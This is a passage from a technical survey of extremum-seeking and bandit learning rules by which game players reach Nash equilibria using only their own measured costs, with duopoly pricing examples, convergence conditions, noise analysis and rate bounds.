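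The first term pulls the error towards zero with strength H_ii|e_i|. Since no rival's error is larger than |e_i|, the rivals can push the other way with a strength of at most Σ|H_ij||e_i|, which is less than H_ii|e_i|. The largest error therefore decays at a rate no slower than the smallest value of k(H_ii − Σ|H_ij|) among the players. The argument still works if each player has a different gain k_i in place of k. Players can therefore choose their own learning speeds without communicating and still converge, provided they all learn slowly compared with the differences between their frequencies.

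*Lie-Bracket Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Bounded Update Rates for Noncooperative Games* (2025) states that such a game, with any number of players, has exactly one Nash equilibrium if H is invertible. However, invertibility does not guarantee convergence. Take J₁ = ½x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and J₂ = ½x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), but H has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues 3 and −1. If the players start with actions of opposite sign, their averaged guesses move apart without limit, because the shared term 2x₁x₂ pushes them apart more strongly than their own quadratic terms pull them back towards zero.

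The scheme can also converge without diagonal dominance. If J₂ has the cross term −2x₁x₂ instead, the game is still not diagonally dominant, but gradient play converges because the game is strongly monotone.

Players cannot easily find out whether their game meets the condition. Each can measure the curvature H_ii of its own cost by multiplying its measured cost by (16/a_i²)(s_i² − ½) and averaging. But *Extremum and Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Delays and PDEs* (2024) notes, in deriving the averages, that a player can't recover the cross terms without information from the others. Frihauf and colleagues write that their conditions are the same as those for model-based methods, but that users are not meant to check them, since users don't know the payoff functions. The theorem explains why the rule works in a class of games, but a firm that can't check whether its market belongs to that class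 can only try the rule and watch whether its price settles.

The proof uses a local averaging theorem, although the paper describes the actual convergence for quadratic payoffs as semi-global. The averaged equations are linear, so their solutions converge from any starting point. The real guesses stay close to the averaged ones on any bounded set if the frequencies are high enough. No fixed tuning works for all starting points, because the update multiplies the probe by the whole cost, which grows with the square of the distance from equilibrium. If firm 1's price is off by a large distance D, its cost is about 5D², and its guess ripples by about 10kD²/(aω). With k = 0.01, a = 0.5 and ω = 100, the ripple is as large as D when D is 500.

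### The duopoly solved by probing

For the two firms, H has rows (10, −5) and (−5, 10), so each firm's own price affects its slope twice as much as the rival's price does. The eigenvalues of H are 5, for errors that are equal for both firms, and 15, for errors that are equal in size but opposite in sign. The averaged error therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−5kt).

Errors in the same direction die out more slowly than errors in opposite directions because each firm's low price makes a low price more attractive to the other. If both prices are 1 too low, firm 1's slope is −10 from its own error and +5 from its rival's, which halves the push towards equilibrium. If firm 1 is 1 too low and firm 2 is 1 too high, firm 1's slope is −15.

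Let both firms start with a guess of 30. Their errors are then −13.33 and −6.67, and the averaged equations give

e₁ = −10e^(−5kt) − 3.33e^(−15kt) and e₂ = −10e^(−5kt) + 3.33e^(−15kt).

With k = 0.01 the averaged prices are as follows.

| Time | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| 20 | 39.49 | 33.15 |
| 60 | 42.83 | 36.17 |
| 100 | 43.27 | 36.60 |

Suppose the firms probe at frequencies 100 and 130 with amplitude a = 0.5. Without a high-pass filter, firm 1's profit of about 889 makes its guess ripple by about 0.36 around the averaged path. The filter removes most of this ripple. Firm 1's own probing lowers its profit by an average of 2.5a² = 0.625, which is less than a thousandth of the total. Its rival's probing has no effect on its average profit, because firm 1's profit is linear in the rival's price.

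Using best response, which requires the demand model and the rival's current price, firm 1 comes within about 0.05 of its equilibrium price on its fourth move. The probing firm knows neither and takes about 106 units of time, or about 1,700 oscillations of its price, to come as close. A filter would allow a higher gain, but even if the firm learned ten times faster, it would need about 170 oscillations.

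Under Li and Başar's condition, best response converges from every starting price in the duopoly, whereas the theorem for probing guarantees convergence only from prices near the equilibrium, or from any bounded range after suitable tuning. Probing nevertheless covers at least as wide a range of games. Where it converges in strictly diagonally dominant quadratic games, best response also converges, because each player's best action moves by less than the largest move among its rivals. Probing also converges in some games where best response diverges, such as the strongly monotone one with cross terms of opposite sign.

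### Payoffs that are not quadratic

*Nash equilibrium seeking for games with non-quadratic payoffs* (Frihauf, Krstic and Başar, 2010) dealt with games with general smooth payoffs. Such games can have several isolated equilibria, so the paper proved only that players who start near a particular stable equilibrium converge to its neighbourhood. The 2012 paper extended the result to players whose payoffs come from a dynamic system that takes time to settle.

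*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking by A Consensus Based Approach* (2016) uses the same local reasoning for a related method. It linearises the pseudogradient near an equilibrium. Gradient play converges exponentially near that equilibrium if every eigenvalue of the pseudogradient's Jacobian at the equilibrium has a positive real part. Diagonal dominance of the Jacobian is one way to ensure this.

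The players also settle slightly away from the equilibrium. Frihauf and co-authors report a bias that grows with the probing amplitudes and with the third derivatives of the payoffs. An expansion like the one for a single agent shows where it comes from. To leading order, player i comes to rest where

∂J_i/∂x_i + (a_i²/8) ∂³J_i/∂x_i³ + Σ_{j≠i} (a_j²/4) ∂³J_i/∂x_i∂x_j² = 0.

The second term is the single-agent bias. The sum is new and can make a player's resting point depend on its rivals' probing amplitudes. A player who lowers its own amplitude reduces only its own part of the error.

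Bias can also spread from one player to another through the game. Take again the shared cost (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁² − 1)², with its equilibria at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The third derivatives of this cost with respect to x₂ are all zero, so player 2's slope estimate has no bias at all. It simply leads player 2 to match player 1. Player 1's estimate does have a bias, 3a₁²x₁, and the resting points satisfy

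x₁ = x₂ = ±√(1 − ¾a₁²).

With a₁ = 0.2, both players settle at 0.985 or −0.985, depending on where they start. Player 2 is off by as much as player 1, and it cannot correct this by changing its own probe. If a₁ exceeds about 1.15, both resting points disappear and the players settle at (0, 0), which is not an equilibrium. A wide probe can free a single agent from a bad minimum, but here it leaves both players on top of the hump.

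The numerical example in the 2012 paper confirmed the bias. It was also the first application of extremum seeking with projection, which keeps a player's action within a permitted range, such as a firm's price at or below a legal maximum. *Fast Seeking of Nash Equilibria without Steady-State Oscillation* describes a later variant for non-quadratic payoffs in which the probing amplitude shrinks to zero near the equilibrium. This removes the permanent oscillation that causes the bias.

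### A continuum of firms

In a very large market, no single firm has a noticeable effect on the others. Since the 1960s, economists have modelled such markets with a continuum of players, one for every point between 0 and 1. A sum over rivals then becomes an integral, which one player's action does not change. Frihauf showed in *Nash equilibrium seeking in noncooperative games and multi-agent deployment to planar curves* that a player can still converge to its equilibrium action using only its own payoff.

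The 2011 paper by Frihauf and colleagues covers two classes of quadratic payoffs. In the first, written as a cost, player s faces

J(s) = c(s)x(s)² − d(s)x(s) ∫p(r)x(r)dr − q(s)x(s) + terms without x(s).

All the players influence player s through one weighted average of their actions, with weights p(r), and d(s) measures how strongly player s responds to it. In the second class, player r's influence on player s can differ for every pair.

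As before, multiplying the cost by the player's own sine gives a square with mean ½ and a cross term with the rivals' probes, which is now an integral over all rivals. Taking the long-run average for each pair of players first gives zero whenever their frequencies differ. Players who share a frequency add nothing to the integral if they make up a set of size zero in the continuum. Because the pairwise averages all stay below a fixed bound, a standard theorem allows the limit and the integral to be exchanged. The players whose frequency is double that of player s drop out in the same way.

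Exact collisions between frequencies therefore matter much less than in a finite game. With finitely many players, each needs its own frequency, but in a continuum even an infinite sequence of players may share one. An abstract for a talk on this research (IEEE, 2010) called the contrast remarkable and proposed energy trading as an application. Each household with a plug-in hybrid car would sell stored electricity back to the grid and learn from its own profit.

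The condition for convergence in the first class is

c(s) > ½ (∫d(r)²dr)^½ (∫p(r)²dr)^½ for every player s.

This condition serves as a form of diagonal dominance, since it requires the curvature of each player's own cost to outweigh the combined influence of the other players. The error bound applies to the squared error averaged over all players, so a few players could remain far from equilibrium without violating it.

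The test of the rule uses a market where marginal costs range from 15 to 25 across firms, and customers' reluctance to buy from each firm ranges from 0.75 to 1.25. The condition holds because the smallest value of c(s) is 0.8 and the right-hand side is about 0.53. The equilibrium prices lie between about 114.3 and 119.3.

One simulation had 1,001 firms, each starting at a price near 100. Each firm had a randomly drawn gain (1 to 5), amplitude (0.1 to 0.2) and frequency (30 to 60 radians per second). After 400 seconds the firms' guesses were close to the equilibrium prices, although nobody had coordinated these settings.

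The theorem alone would not have predicted such a good result by that time. For this market, its decay rate is the smallest value of gain times squared amplitude, divided by the largest reluctance. With the extreme values of the ranges, this is 0.01/1.25 = 0.008 per second. The constant in front of the exponential is the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of gain times squared amplitude, which is 20. At 400 seconds the bound on the squared error is therefore 20e^(−3.2), or about 82 per cent, of the initial squared error. The bound is this loose because it is calculated as if every firm learned as slowly as the slowest possible one. A typical firm in the simulation learned about seven times faster. For a firm with the lowest gain and amplitude and the highest reluctance, the price would still have been just under 1 below equilibrium after 400 seconds.

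### What the rule asks of the players

The players need no common clock, but each must align its measured cost in time with its own probe. If the measurement arrives with a delay D, the mean of the product of probe and response is multiplied by cos(ω_i D). At a probing frequency of 100 radians per second, a delay of 0.016 seconds removes the slope signal almost completely, and a slightly longer delay reverses its sign, which drives the player away from its best action. A player that knows the delay can compensate by shifting the sine by which it multiplies the measurement. The measured cost must also reflect all players' current actions.

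Each player must also keep to its own frequency. The rule gives no protection against a player who adds its rival's sine to its own action. The colliding frequencies in the duopoly show how much damage this can do, and in 2024 researchers began to study players who do it on purpose. Even when no player means harm, someone must ensure that the frequencies differ, or the players must draw them at random and hope they are far enough apart.

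The method may be too slow for many real markets. If a firm sees its profit once a day and needs eight measurements to trace one oscillation, 170 oscillations take almost four years. Demand and costs would have changed before then. The 2011 paper suggests electronic markets, where prices can change and payoffs arrive within seconds. The basic rule also updates continuously. *Distributed Event-Triggered Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Noncooperative Games* (Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this with a scheme for any number of players that updates the slope estimates only when a triggering condition holds.

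Adding players brings the probing frequencies closer together. Suppose each player draws a frequency at random between 30 and 60, and that a gap below 0.1 is too small for the speed at which they learn. With two players, the chance that their frequencies are too close is less than 1 per cent. With ten players there are 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is too close is about 26 per cent. With fifty players, a close pair is almost certain. Assigning the frequencies in advance prevents close pairs from arising by chance, but in a fixed band the gaps are still inversely proportional to the number of players, and learning must slow down accordingly. A wider band solves the problem only if the costs respond fast enough to the highest frequencies.

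The 1,001 simulated firms had probing frequencies only 0.03 apart on average, so the probes of two firms with neighbouring frequencies took about 200 seconds, half the length of the simulation, to drift through one full cycle relative to each other. This crowding did little harm because each rival contributed only about a thousandth of the influence on a firm's profit, and very few rivals had frequencies close to the firm's own.

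Convergence also requires each player's influence on the others to shrink as the group grows. If a third firm joined the duopoly, with every firm's own effect still at 10 and each cross effect still at −5, the combined effect of two rivals would exactly cancel a firm's own effect, and an error shared by all three firms would never decay. The hardest case for frequency choice is thus a group of several dozen players in which each still depends strongly on a few others. If the costs are quadratic, players who do not affect each other's costs can share a frequency, so such a group may need far fewer frequencies than it has members.

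## Noise, random probing and rates of convergence, 2010 to 2026

So far the players have measured their costs exactly. A real firm's profit also varies with the weather, with holidays and by chance. Over any stretch of days, some of this variation coincides with the firm's own price changes, and the firm mistakes it for part of the slope of profit against price.

### Why a constant gain leaves a permanent error

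Let the players act in rounds, numbered by k, and write η for the gain per round. A single player whose cost measurement in round k contains an error v_k updates its guess by

u_{k+1} = u_k − (2η/a)(J(x_k) + v_k) sin ωk.

If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², they do not bias the guess. But each one gives it a random push, with a variance of 2η²σ²/a² on average. Learning meanwhile removes a fraction of about 2ηJ″ of the squared error in every round. The pushes and the learning balance when the mean-square error is

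ησ²/(a²J″).

The error will not fall below this level, however long the player waits. Halving the gain halves the mean-square error but also halves the speed of learning.

Suppose that in the duopoly η = 0.001 and a = 0.5, each firm's profit figure is typically off by 20 (about 2 per cent of what firm 1 earns), and a high-pass filter removes the constant part of the profit. With the same balance worked out for two linked prices, each firm's guess is typically 0.46 away from equilibrium, nearly as far as the probe moves the price.

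### Shrinking the gain and the amplitude

Statisticians have known a remedy since 1951, when Robbins and Monro introduced stochastic approximation. The gain shrinks over the rounds, so later errors move the guess less and less. In *Stochastic Extremum Seeking With Applications to Mobile Sensor Networks* (2009), Stanković and Stipanović applied this method to a single agent that probes with a sine wave. They also let the wave's amplitude shrink, which removes the lasting oscillation and the bias that comes with it.

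Their update multiplies the cost by a gain g_k without dividing by the amplitude a_k, so the average learning step is proportional to g_k a_k. Both sequences decrease to zero, and they must satisfy

Σ g_k a_k = ∞, Σ g_k² < ∞ and Σ g_k a_k² < ∞.

If the first sum were finite, the guess could stop short of the optimum because its steps shrank too quickly. The second condition keeps the total variance of the random pushes finite. The third limits what the square of the probe adds to the measured cost. Under these conditions the guess converges to the optimum almost surely (with probability one) and in mean square. The theorem is local and assumes that the error stays bounded.

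Stanković, Johansson and Stipanović (2012) extended the idea to games in *Distributed seeking of Nash equilibria with applications to mobile sensor networks*. Each player has only noisy measurements of its own cost, and the players' actions converge almost surely to a Nash equilibrium. The method also covers players with linear dynamics, such as vehicles.

Stanković and Johansson, in *Distributed Mobility and Power Control*, state the conditions as power laws. Player i uses a gain proportional to k^(−m_g) and an amplitude proportional to k^(−m_a), where

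½ < m_g < 1, 0 < m_a < ½ and m_g + m_a ≤ 1.

The lower limit on m_g makes the sum of g_k² finite, and the limit on m_g + m_a makes the sum of g_k a_k infinite. The single-agent paper's third condition would also require m_g + 2m_a > 1, but the conditions for games omit this requirement. Players may choose their own constants of proportionality, but all use the same two exponents.

The frequencies must lie between 0 and π per round and differ from one another, but one may be double another or the sum of two others. With constant amplitudes, such relations shift the point where the process settles. The shift is smaller for smaller amplitudes, and here it eventually disappears.

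Exact convergence requires slower learning. Stanković and Johansson simulated five radio links, each adjusting its transmission power, with exponents of 0.6 and 0.25. The learning step then shrinks as k^(−0.85). The sum of k^(−0.85) is about 13 after a thousand rounds and about 47 after a million, so the last 999,000 rounds add less than three times as much learning as the first thousand. To speed up learning, they added a floor of 0.01 to both the gain and the amplitude. By the end of the 100-round simulation, the floor made up more than half of the gain. With the floor, neither sequence tends to zero, so the theorem does not apply to the players they simulated.

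### From rounds back to continuous time

Hanif, Tembine and colleagues (2012), in *On the Convergence of a Nash Seeking Algorithm*, studied payoffs that depend on a changing state the players do not observe, such as the quality of a radio channel. They kept the amplitude of the sine waves constant and shrank only the step size λ_k, for example as 1/(k + 1). The argument of the sine is the frequency times the sum of all step sizes so far, so it advances by a smaller angle each round. Each oscillation therefore takes more rounds than the one before and averages over more noise.

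Hanif and co-authors proved that the players' path converges almost surely to a solution of the continuous-time equations, with each payoff replaced by its mean over the random state. What is known about the continuous rule therefore carries over to players who act in rounds and measure noisy payoffs. These players still reach only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because the amplitude stays constant. As in the single-agent theorem, the proof assumes that the actions stay bounded. For a constant step size, they give a bound on the error instead of convergence.

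With λ_k = 1/(k + 1) and a frequency of 10, each oscillation takes about 1.9 times as many rounds as the one before, and the first twenty together take more than 400,000 rounds.

Another approach keeps the gain constant. *Stochastic Averaging in Discrete Time and Its Applications to Extremum Seeking* (2015) proves an averaging theorem for discrete-time systems under random perturbation and applies it to a single agent with measurement noise. The theorem requires the update to be only locally Lipschitz, whereas earlier theorems required a global Lipschitz condition that rules out even quadratic costs. It establishes a weaker form of convergence than almost sure convergence, but does not assume that the algorithm stays bounded.

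### Random signals in place of sine waves

Sine waves work because the product of two different ones averages to zero. Independent random signals with mean zero have the same property. Liu and Krstic (2011), in *Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with General Nonlinear Payoffs*, built a learning rule on this fact. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs*, restate it as

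x_i = u_i + a_i f_i(ξ_i),

du_i/dt = −(ηγ_i/a_i) J_i(x) f_i(ξ_i).

Here ξ_i is a signal that wanders at random around zero, typically an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which a steady pull towards zero keeps from drifting away. Each player generates its own, independently of the others. The function f_i is bounded and odd, so it keeps the probe within limits and treats both directions alike. The constant γ_i is one divided by the mean of f_i². (Tang, Krstic and Poveda print the mean itself, but their averaged equation requires the reciprocal.)

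For quadratic costs the average follows in the same way as before. Write f_i for f_i(ξ_i). The term J_i(u)f_i has mean zero because f_i is odd. The products f_i f_j have mean zero for different players because the signals are independent, and products of three have mean zero by symmetry. Only the player's own square survives, γ_i cancels it, and

du_i/dt = −η ∂J_i/∂x_i.

A sine wave has a mean square of ½, which gives γ_i = 2 and brings back the familiar multiplier 2/a.

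When players probe with independent random signals, nobody has to assign them different frequencies or rule out forbidden combinations, and fifty players need no wider a frequency band than two. Sine waves of high enough frequency keep the error below its bound at all later times, but with random signals there is always a small chance that the players are driven away from the equilibrium. The theorem therefore guarantees only that, as the signals fluctuate faster, the probability that the error stays within its bound throughout a certain period tends to one, and the length of that period tends to infinity. Like the original theorem for sine waves, it covers only players who start close enough to the equilibrium.

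Interference between two random signals also accumulates like the steps of a random walk, and only learning limits how far it moves a player's guess, whereas interference between two sine waves moves the guess back and forth by a fixed amount. A rival's random probe therefore affects a player much as measurement noise does, even when the measurements are exact.

### The same rule in bandit learning

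Machine-learning researchers reached almost the same rule by studying bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action it has just taken. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan showed in 2005 how a single player can estimate a gradient from one such payoff per round. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos applied this method to games in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (2018).

Let player i's action consist of n numbers, such as the prices of n products. In each round every player draws a direction μ_i at random from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length one, and plays u_i + δμ_i. The radius δ says how far it probes. The player then measures its cost, forms the estimate

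(n/δ) J_i(u + δμ) μ_i,

and moves u_i against this estimate by a step size η_k. If necessary, it pulls u_i back to where the next probe will still be a permitted action.

With a single price, the sphere consists of the two points +1 and −1, and the player tosses a coin. The mean of the estimate over the player's own coin is

(J(u + δ) − J(u − δ))/(2δ),

which is the slope of the cost averaged over the interval from u − δ to u + δ. For a quadratic cost it equals J′(u) exactly. For other smooth costs it exceeds J′(u) by about δ²J‴/6, the bias that a square wave of amplitude δ also produces. A random coin and a square wave take the same two values equally often, so to this order they measure the same slope.

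Every part of the estimator has a counterpart in the sinusoidal rule:

| Part | Sine wave | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | a sin ω_i t | δμ_i |
| Multiplier | 2/a, because the sine has mean square ½ | n/δ, because each coordinate of μ_i has mean square 1/n |
| What separates the players | Different frequencies | Independent draws |
| What the average runs over | Time | Possible draws |
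| Speed of learning | Gain k | Step size η_k |

For n = 2, even the multipliers are the same. A player who probes one price with a cosine and another with a sine of the same frequency moves the probe steadily around the unit circle, while the bandit player chooses points on it at random.

Suppose firm 1 follows the bandit rule with a guess of 40, its rival charges 35, and δ is 1. At a price of 41 firm 1 earns 770, and at 39 it earns 720. Both profits are positive, so the rule moves the guess towards whichever price the firm has just tried. The guess goes up by 770η after a high price and down by 720η after a low one. The firm moves the wrong way half the time, and it learns only because the upward moves are slightly larger. They raise the guess by an average of 25η per round, and 25 is the slope of the firm's profit at 40.

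Measuring the cost at both ends of the probe would avoid most of this waste, because the constant part of the cost cancels in the difference. Simultaneous perturbation, which J. C. Spall introduced in 1992, does this by varying all the coordinates of an action at once, at random, and comparing two measurements. In a game, however, a player can't stop its rivals from changing their actions between the two measurements. *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games* (Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff, 2021) notes that such methods need more explicit coordination among the players. Payoff-based rules are meant to work without coordination. *Efficient Distributed Learning in Stochastic Non-cooperative Games* (2022) remarks that most existing methods rely on a centre in two-way contact with all players or on agents who exchange information. A player on its own can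 still subtract a running average of its past costs, as the high-pass filter does.

### How many rounds the players need

A smaller radius δ makes the estimate less biased but noisier, because the multiplier n/δ grows. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026), which is mainly about players who exploit a rival's probing, derives a bound that shows this trade-off. The argument for two players in a strongly monotone game, when neither exploits the other's probing, is as follows.

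Let J̄ be the largest cost, in absolute value, that either player can face. Each estimate is then at most nJ̄/δ long, so the squared length of the two players' joint estimate is at most 2n²J̄²/δ². Its bias is at most bδ for some constant b. Strong monotonicity with constant κ pulls the players towards the equilibrium, and half of that pull is enough to absorb the part of the bias that grows with the distance. If e_k is the distance from equilibrium in round k, what remains is

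E[e_{k+1}²] ≤ (1 − κη_k) E[e_k²] + 2n²J̄²η_k²/δ² + b²δ²η_k/κ,

where E denotes the mean over all random draws. (To be exact, e_k is the distance to the equilibrium of a slightly smaller game, which leaves the players room to probe at the edge of their permitted actions. This adds another error proportional to δ.)

Now let the step size shrink as η_k = q/(κk) with q above one. The noise term falls as 1/k² and the pull only as 1/k, so the error that noise sustains falls as 1/k. The bias term and the pull shrink together, so the error from bias stays at a level proportional to δ². The result is

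E[e_k²] ≤ M/(δ²k) + Rδ²,

where M grows as n² and R does not depend on δ or k. Measurement noise of variance σ² would only add σ² to J̄² and so raise M.

To bring the mean-square error down to a target ε, give each term half of it. The second term requires δ² = ε/(2R). The first then becomes 2MR/(εk), which is at most ε/2 once

k ≥ 4MR/ε².

Since M grows as n² and the total dimension is d = 2n, the number of rounds is of the order of d²/ε². The target ε is a squared distance, so halving the distance to equilibrium takes sixteen times as many rounds.

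Bravo and co-authors had proved a weaker rate, of order d²/ε³, and conjectured that games should be no harder than single-player problems, for which 1/ε² was known. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff confirmed the conjecture. They observed that the estimate is unbiased for a game in which every cost is smoothed over the radius δ. The players are therefore running ordinary noisy gradient play on the smoothed game, whose equilibrium lies within order δ of the true one. This smoothed game must be strongly monotone, which they ensured by assuming that the second derivatives in the pseudogradient's Jacobian do not change too abruptly. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda do not need this assumption because they treat the smoothing as a bounded error in the original game.

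Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove only an upper bound, though they call the rate optimal. The argument for optimality comes from the single-agent problem, for which Bravo and colleagues refer to a best attainable rate that their own result nearly matched. A single-agent problem is a game with one player, so no rule for all strongly monotone games can beat the best single-agent rate.

The expression d²/ε² also omits a factor that depends on the number of players, N. In the detailed bound of Drusvyatskiy and co-authors on the number of rounds, this factor grows as N³. If each player chooses one number, then d = N, and the bound grows as N⁵. The number of rounds actually needed may be much lower, since several steps of the proof use loose estimates.

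### What the rate means for the duopoly

The trade-off doesn't arise in quadratic games if the equilibrium lies well inside the permitted range. Smoothing a quadratic cost doesn't change its slope, so the term Rδ² disappears. The firms can then keep a wide probe, and the number of rounds grows only as 1/ε.

Suppose both firms toss coins with δ = 2 and use η_k = 0.2/k, which is 1/(κk) in the duopoly. Linearising near the equilibrium gives a total mean-square error for the two prices of about 5,000/k, so it takes about 5,000 rounds to reduce the error to 1. If each firm first subtracts an accurate average of its past profits, this takes about 200 rounds. Nearly all the noise in the simple rule comes from multiplying the whole profit by the coin toss, when only the change in profit carries information.

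With prices between 30 and 50, the constants in the general theorem of Drusvyatskiy and co-authors give a far higher figure, about 3 × 10¹¹ rounds to reach the same error. The theorem has to cover costs that are not quadratic, so it uses a probe of only 0.008. It is useful for showing how the number of rounds scales with ε, but a firm couldn't use it to plan its learning.

Choosing the step size is also difficult in practice because it depends on κ, which the players do not know. If the firms believed that κ was 50 when it was actually 5, and so used η_k = 0.02/k, the part of the error common to both prices would fall only as k^(−0.1). Reducing it tenfold would take ten billion rounds.

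The power laws of Stanković and Johansson offer a way round this. In their notation, a step size proportional to 1/k and a radius proportional to k^(−¼), the best radius for a given number of rounds, correspond to m_g = ¾ and m_a = ¼. These exponents add up to one, the largest sum the conditions allow. With a slightly smaller sum, the total learning grows as a power of k instead of a logarithm, so a misjudged constant delays the players much less.

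### Are sine waves slower or faster?

Theorems on sinusoidal schemes rarely give the number of rounds the players need. For example, in *An extremum seeking algorithm for monotone Nash equilibrium problems*, Krilašević and Grammatico (2021) multiply the cost by 2/a and by the probe, as in the table above, and prove semi-global practical stability. Their theorem gives neither the tuning needed for a given tolerance nor the time the players take. But it holds on every run, while the bandit bound limits an average over many runs, some of which may end far from equilibrium.

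The formulas above allow a rough comparison. If the played action, including the probe, must come within a distance r of equilibrium, then ε = r² and the amplitude a must be of order r.

With exact measurements and no filter, a sine wave makes the guess ripple by an amount of order η/a, so a gain of order r² is small enough. The error decays exponentially at a rate proportional to the gain, and the players need on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds. The random rule needs far more, on the order of 1/ε², because random pushes cancel only in the long run, while the sine wave's ripple cancels in every cycle.

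With noisy measurements, the mean-square error ησ²/(a²J″) must be at most r², so the gain must be of order r⁴. The sinusoidal rule then needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε) rounds, the same as the random rule apart from the logarithm. Sine waves therefore have a large advantage when measurements are nearly exact, as they may be on a machine, but little when noise dominates, as it does in most markets. This estimate is not a theorem, and it leaves out constants and the number of players.

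### Do firms, people or animals learn this way?

The examples with firms and prices suggest that extremum seeking might describe how real decision-makers learn. Tang, Krstic and Poveda write that many practical systems, including biological ones, find good operating points by random probing. They offer this as a reason to study random signals and do not test it. Bravo and co-authors argue that a player who sees only its own payoffs may not even know it is in a game, and that its most sensible choice is then a "no-regret" rule, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed action would have done. Their argument is about what a player should do, and it may or may not describe what players actually do.

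The studies described here prove theorems, and some also simulate players programmed to follow the rule. None compares the rule with the behaviour of firms, people or animals.

If the sinusoidal version is right, each firm's price should contain a small regular oscillation at its own frequency, which continues after the average price has settled. Price records could refute this prediction. Price changes that follow the weekly cycle would not count as such an oscillation, since a firm's rivals would share that frequency.

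The random version is easier to believe but harder to test. Many trial-and-error rules tend to repeat changes that raised profit, so evidence that firms experiment with prices would not single out this one. The simple bandit rule is distinctive because a profitable firm that has just tried a higher price would raise its usual price even if profit fell. Adding the same amount to all the firm's profits would also make its prices more erratic without changing where they settle. Neither would happen with a manager who compares this week's profit with last week's. Subtracting an average of past profits makes the rule behave more like such a manager, but also makes it harder to distinguish from other rules that reward improvement.

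Slow learning is another obstacle. With exact profit figures and one price change a day, the duopoly's 5,000 rounds would take almost fourteen years, and the 200 rounds needed when an average is subtracted would take more than six months. Real profit figures are noisy, so both would take longer. If firms find good prices faster than this, they must be using information besides their own profits, such as their rivals' posted prices or some idea of what customers want.

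## Which games the players can solve: wider guarantees from 2011 to 2026

On average, players follow gradient play whether they probe with sine waves or at random, so reaching an equilibrium depends on the game. The 2012 theorem covers quadratic games with diagonal dominance and players who start near the equilibrium. Later work extended the guarantee through new proofs for much the same rule or through new rules.

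### Potential games and the Lie bracket

A driver cannot push a car sideways into a parking space, but can get it there by alternating forward and backward moves with turns of the wheel. The sideways motion arises because the order of the moves matters. Mathematicians measure this effect with the Lie bracket. For two velocities b₁(x) and b₂(x) that depend on a single position x, it is

[b₁, b₂](x) = b₂′(x) b₁(x) − b₁′(x) b₂(x).

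Dürr, Stanković and colleagues (2011), in *Lie Bracket Approximation of Extremum Seeking Systems*, observed that a probing agent moves in the same way. Written for a cost, their rule for one player is

dx/dt = α√ω cos ωt − √ω J(x) sin ωt.

To see why x drifts downhill, replace the two oscillations by four short moves. The agent goes right by a small distance h, then moves by −h times the cost it measures there. It goes left by h, then moves by +h times the cost it now measures. The moves to the right and left cancel, and the other two leave

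−h(J(x + h) − J(x)) ≈ −h²J′(x),

which is a small step down the slope. The number of such loops per unit of time grows in proportion to ω, while h shrinks as 1/√ω, so the total drift stays the same however fast the agent oscillates.

For any rule of the form dx/dt = √ω(b₁(x) cos ωt + b₂(x) sin ωt), the slow motion is half the Lie bracket. Here b₁ = α and b₂ = −J. The derivative of b₁ is zero, so the bracket is −αJ′, and the approximating system is

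dz/dt = −(α/2) J′(z).

This is the standard rule in another form, except that the probe's amplitude shrinks as its frequency rises. The term α√ω cos ωt is the speed of a probe with amplitude a = α/√ω, and the rest is the usual update with gain k = α/2. At high frequency, the bias that a wide probe causes disappears, but the update (2k/a times the cost) grows, and the ordinary averaging theorem no longer applies directly.

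A small probe also needs a much higher frequency to keep the ripple in the guess small. For the cost (x − 2)² with k = 0.1, ω = 100 and a guess of 5, a probe of amplitude 0.5 made the guess ripple by 0.036. When the amplitude a is tied to the frequency, a is only 0.02 and the ripple is 9/√100 = 0.9. Reducing the ripple to 0.036 would take a frequency of 62,500. A high-pass filter, which Dürr and co-authors include in their design for several agents, removes much of this ripple.

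Dürr and colleagues proved that the real system's path stays as close as desired to the approximating system's path over any fixed length of time, if ω is high enough. When the approximating system is stable, this is enough to keep the real system near the target indefinitely. Suppose the approximating system halves its distance from the target within a time T. The real system then ends that period at little more than half its initial distance. Repeating the comparison from there shrinks the error until it is about as small as the gap between the two systems. A target that is locally stable for the approximating system is therefore locally practically stable for the real one, and global stability of the approximating system gives semi-global practical stability. The theorems don't give a threshold for ω.

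With several players, brackets between signals of different frequencies vanish, and each player descends the slope of its own cost. In a potential game these slopes are also the slopes of the common function P. If player i learns with gain k_i, P changes along the averaged path at the rate

dP/dt = −Σ k_i (∂P/∂x_i)²,

so it falls until every player's slope is zero. Dürr and co-authors obtain a semi-global result if P grows without limit in every direction and its slopes all vanish only at global minima. The duopoly meets both conditions. The shared cost (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁² − 1)² does not, because its slopes also vanish at (0, 0), which is not a minimum of the cost. The theorem then guarantees convergence only from near one of the two equilibria.

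The players' probing frequencies only have to be different rational multiples of a common value, so one player may probe at twice the frequency of another. With fixed amplitudes, this would shift the point where the players settle, but here the shift disappears as the amplitudes shrink.

In the simulation, three agents move in a plane with frequencies ω, 2ω and 3ω. Their payoffs contain squares, a sine and an exponential of one another's positions, yet the agents converge even at ω = 10, and at ω = 100 they follow the approximating system closely. The example is easier than it looks because the other agents' positions change an agent's payoff but not its best position, which for agent a is always (1, 1). The simulation therefore tests resistance to disturbance more than learning in a game.

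### Putting the cost inside the sine

In all these rules a large cost produces a large update. A firm with heavy fixed costs would have to change its price violently, and a machine may not be able to move so fast. *Lie-Bracket Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Bounded Update Rates for Noncooperative Games* avoids this by using the measured cost to shift the phase of an oscillation:

dx_i/dt = √(α_i ω_i) cos(ω_i t + k_i J_i(x)).

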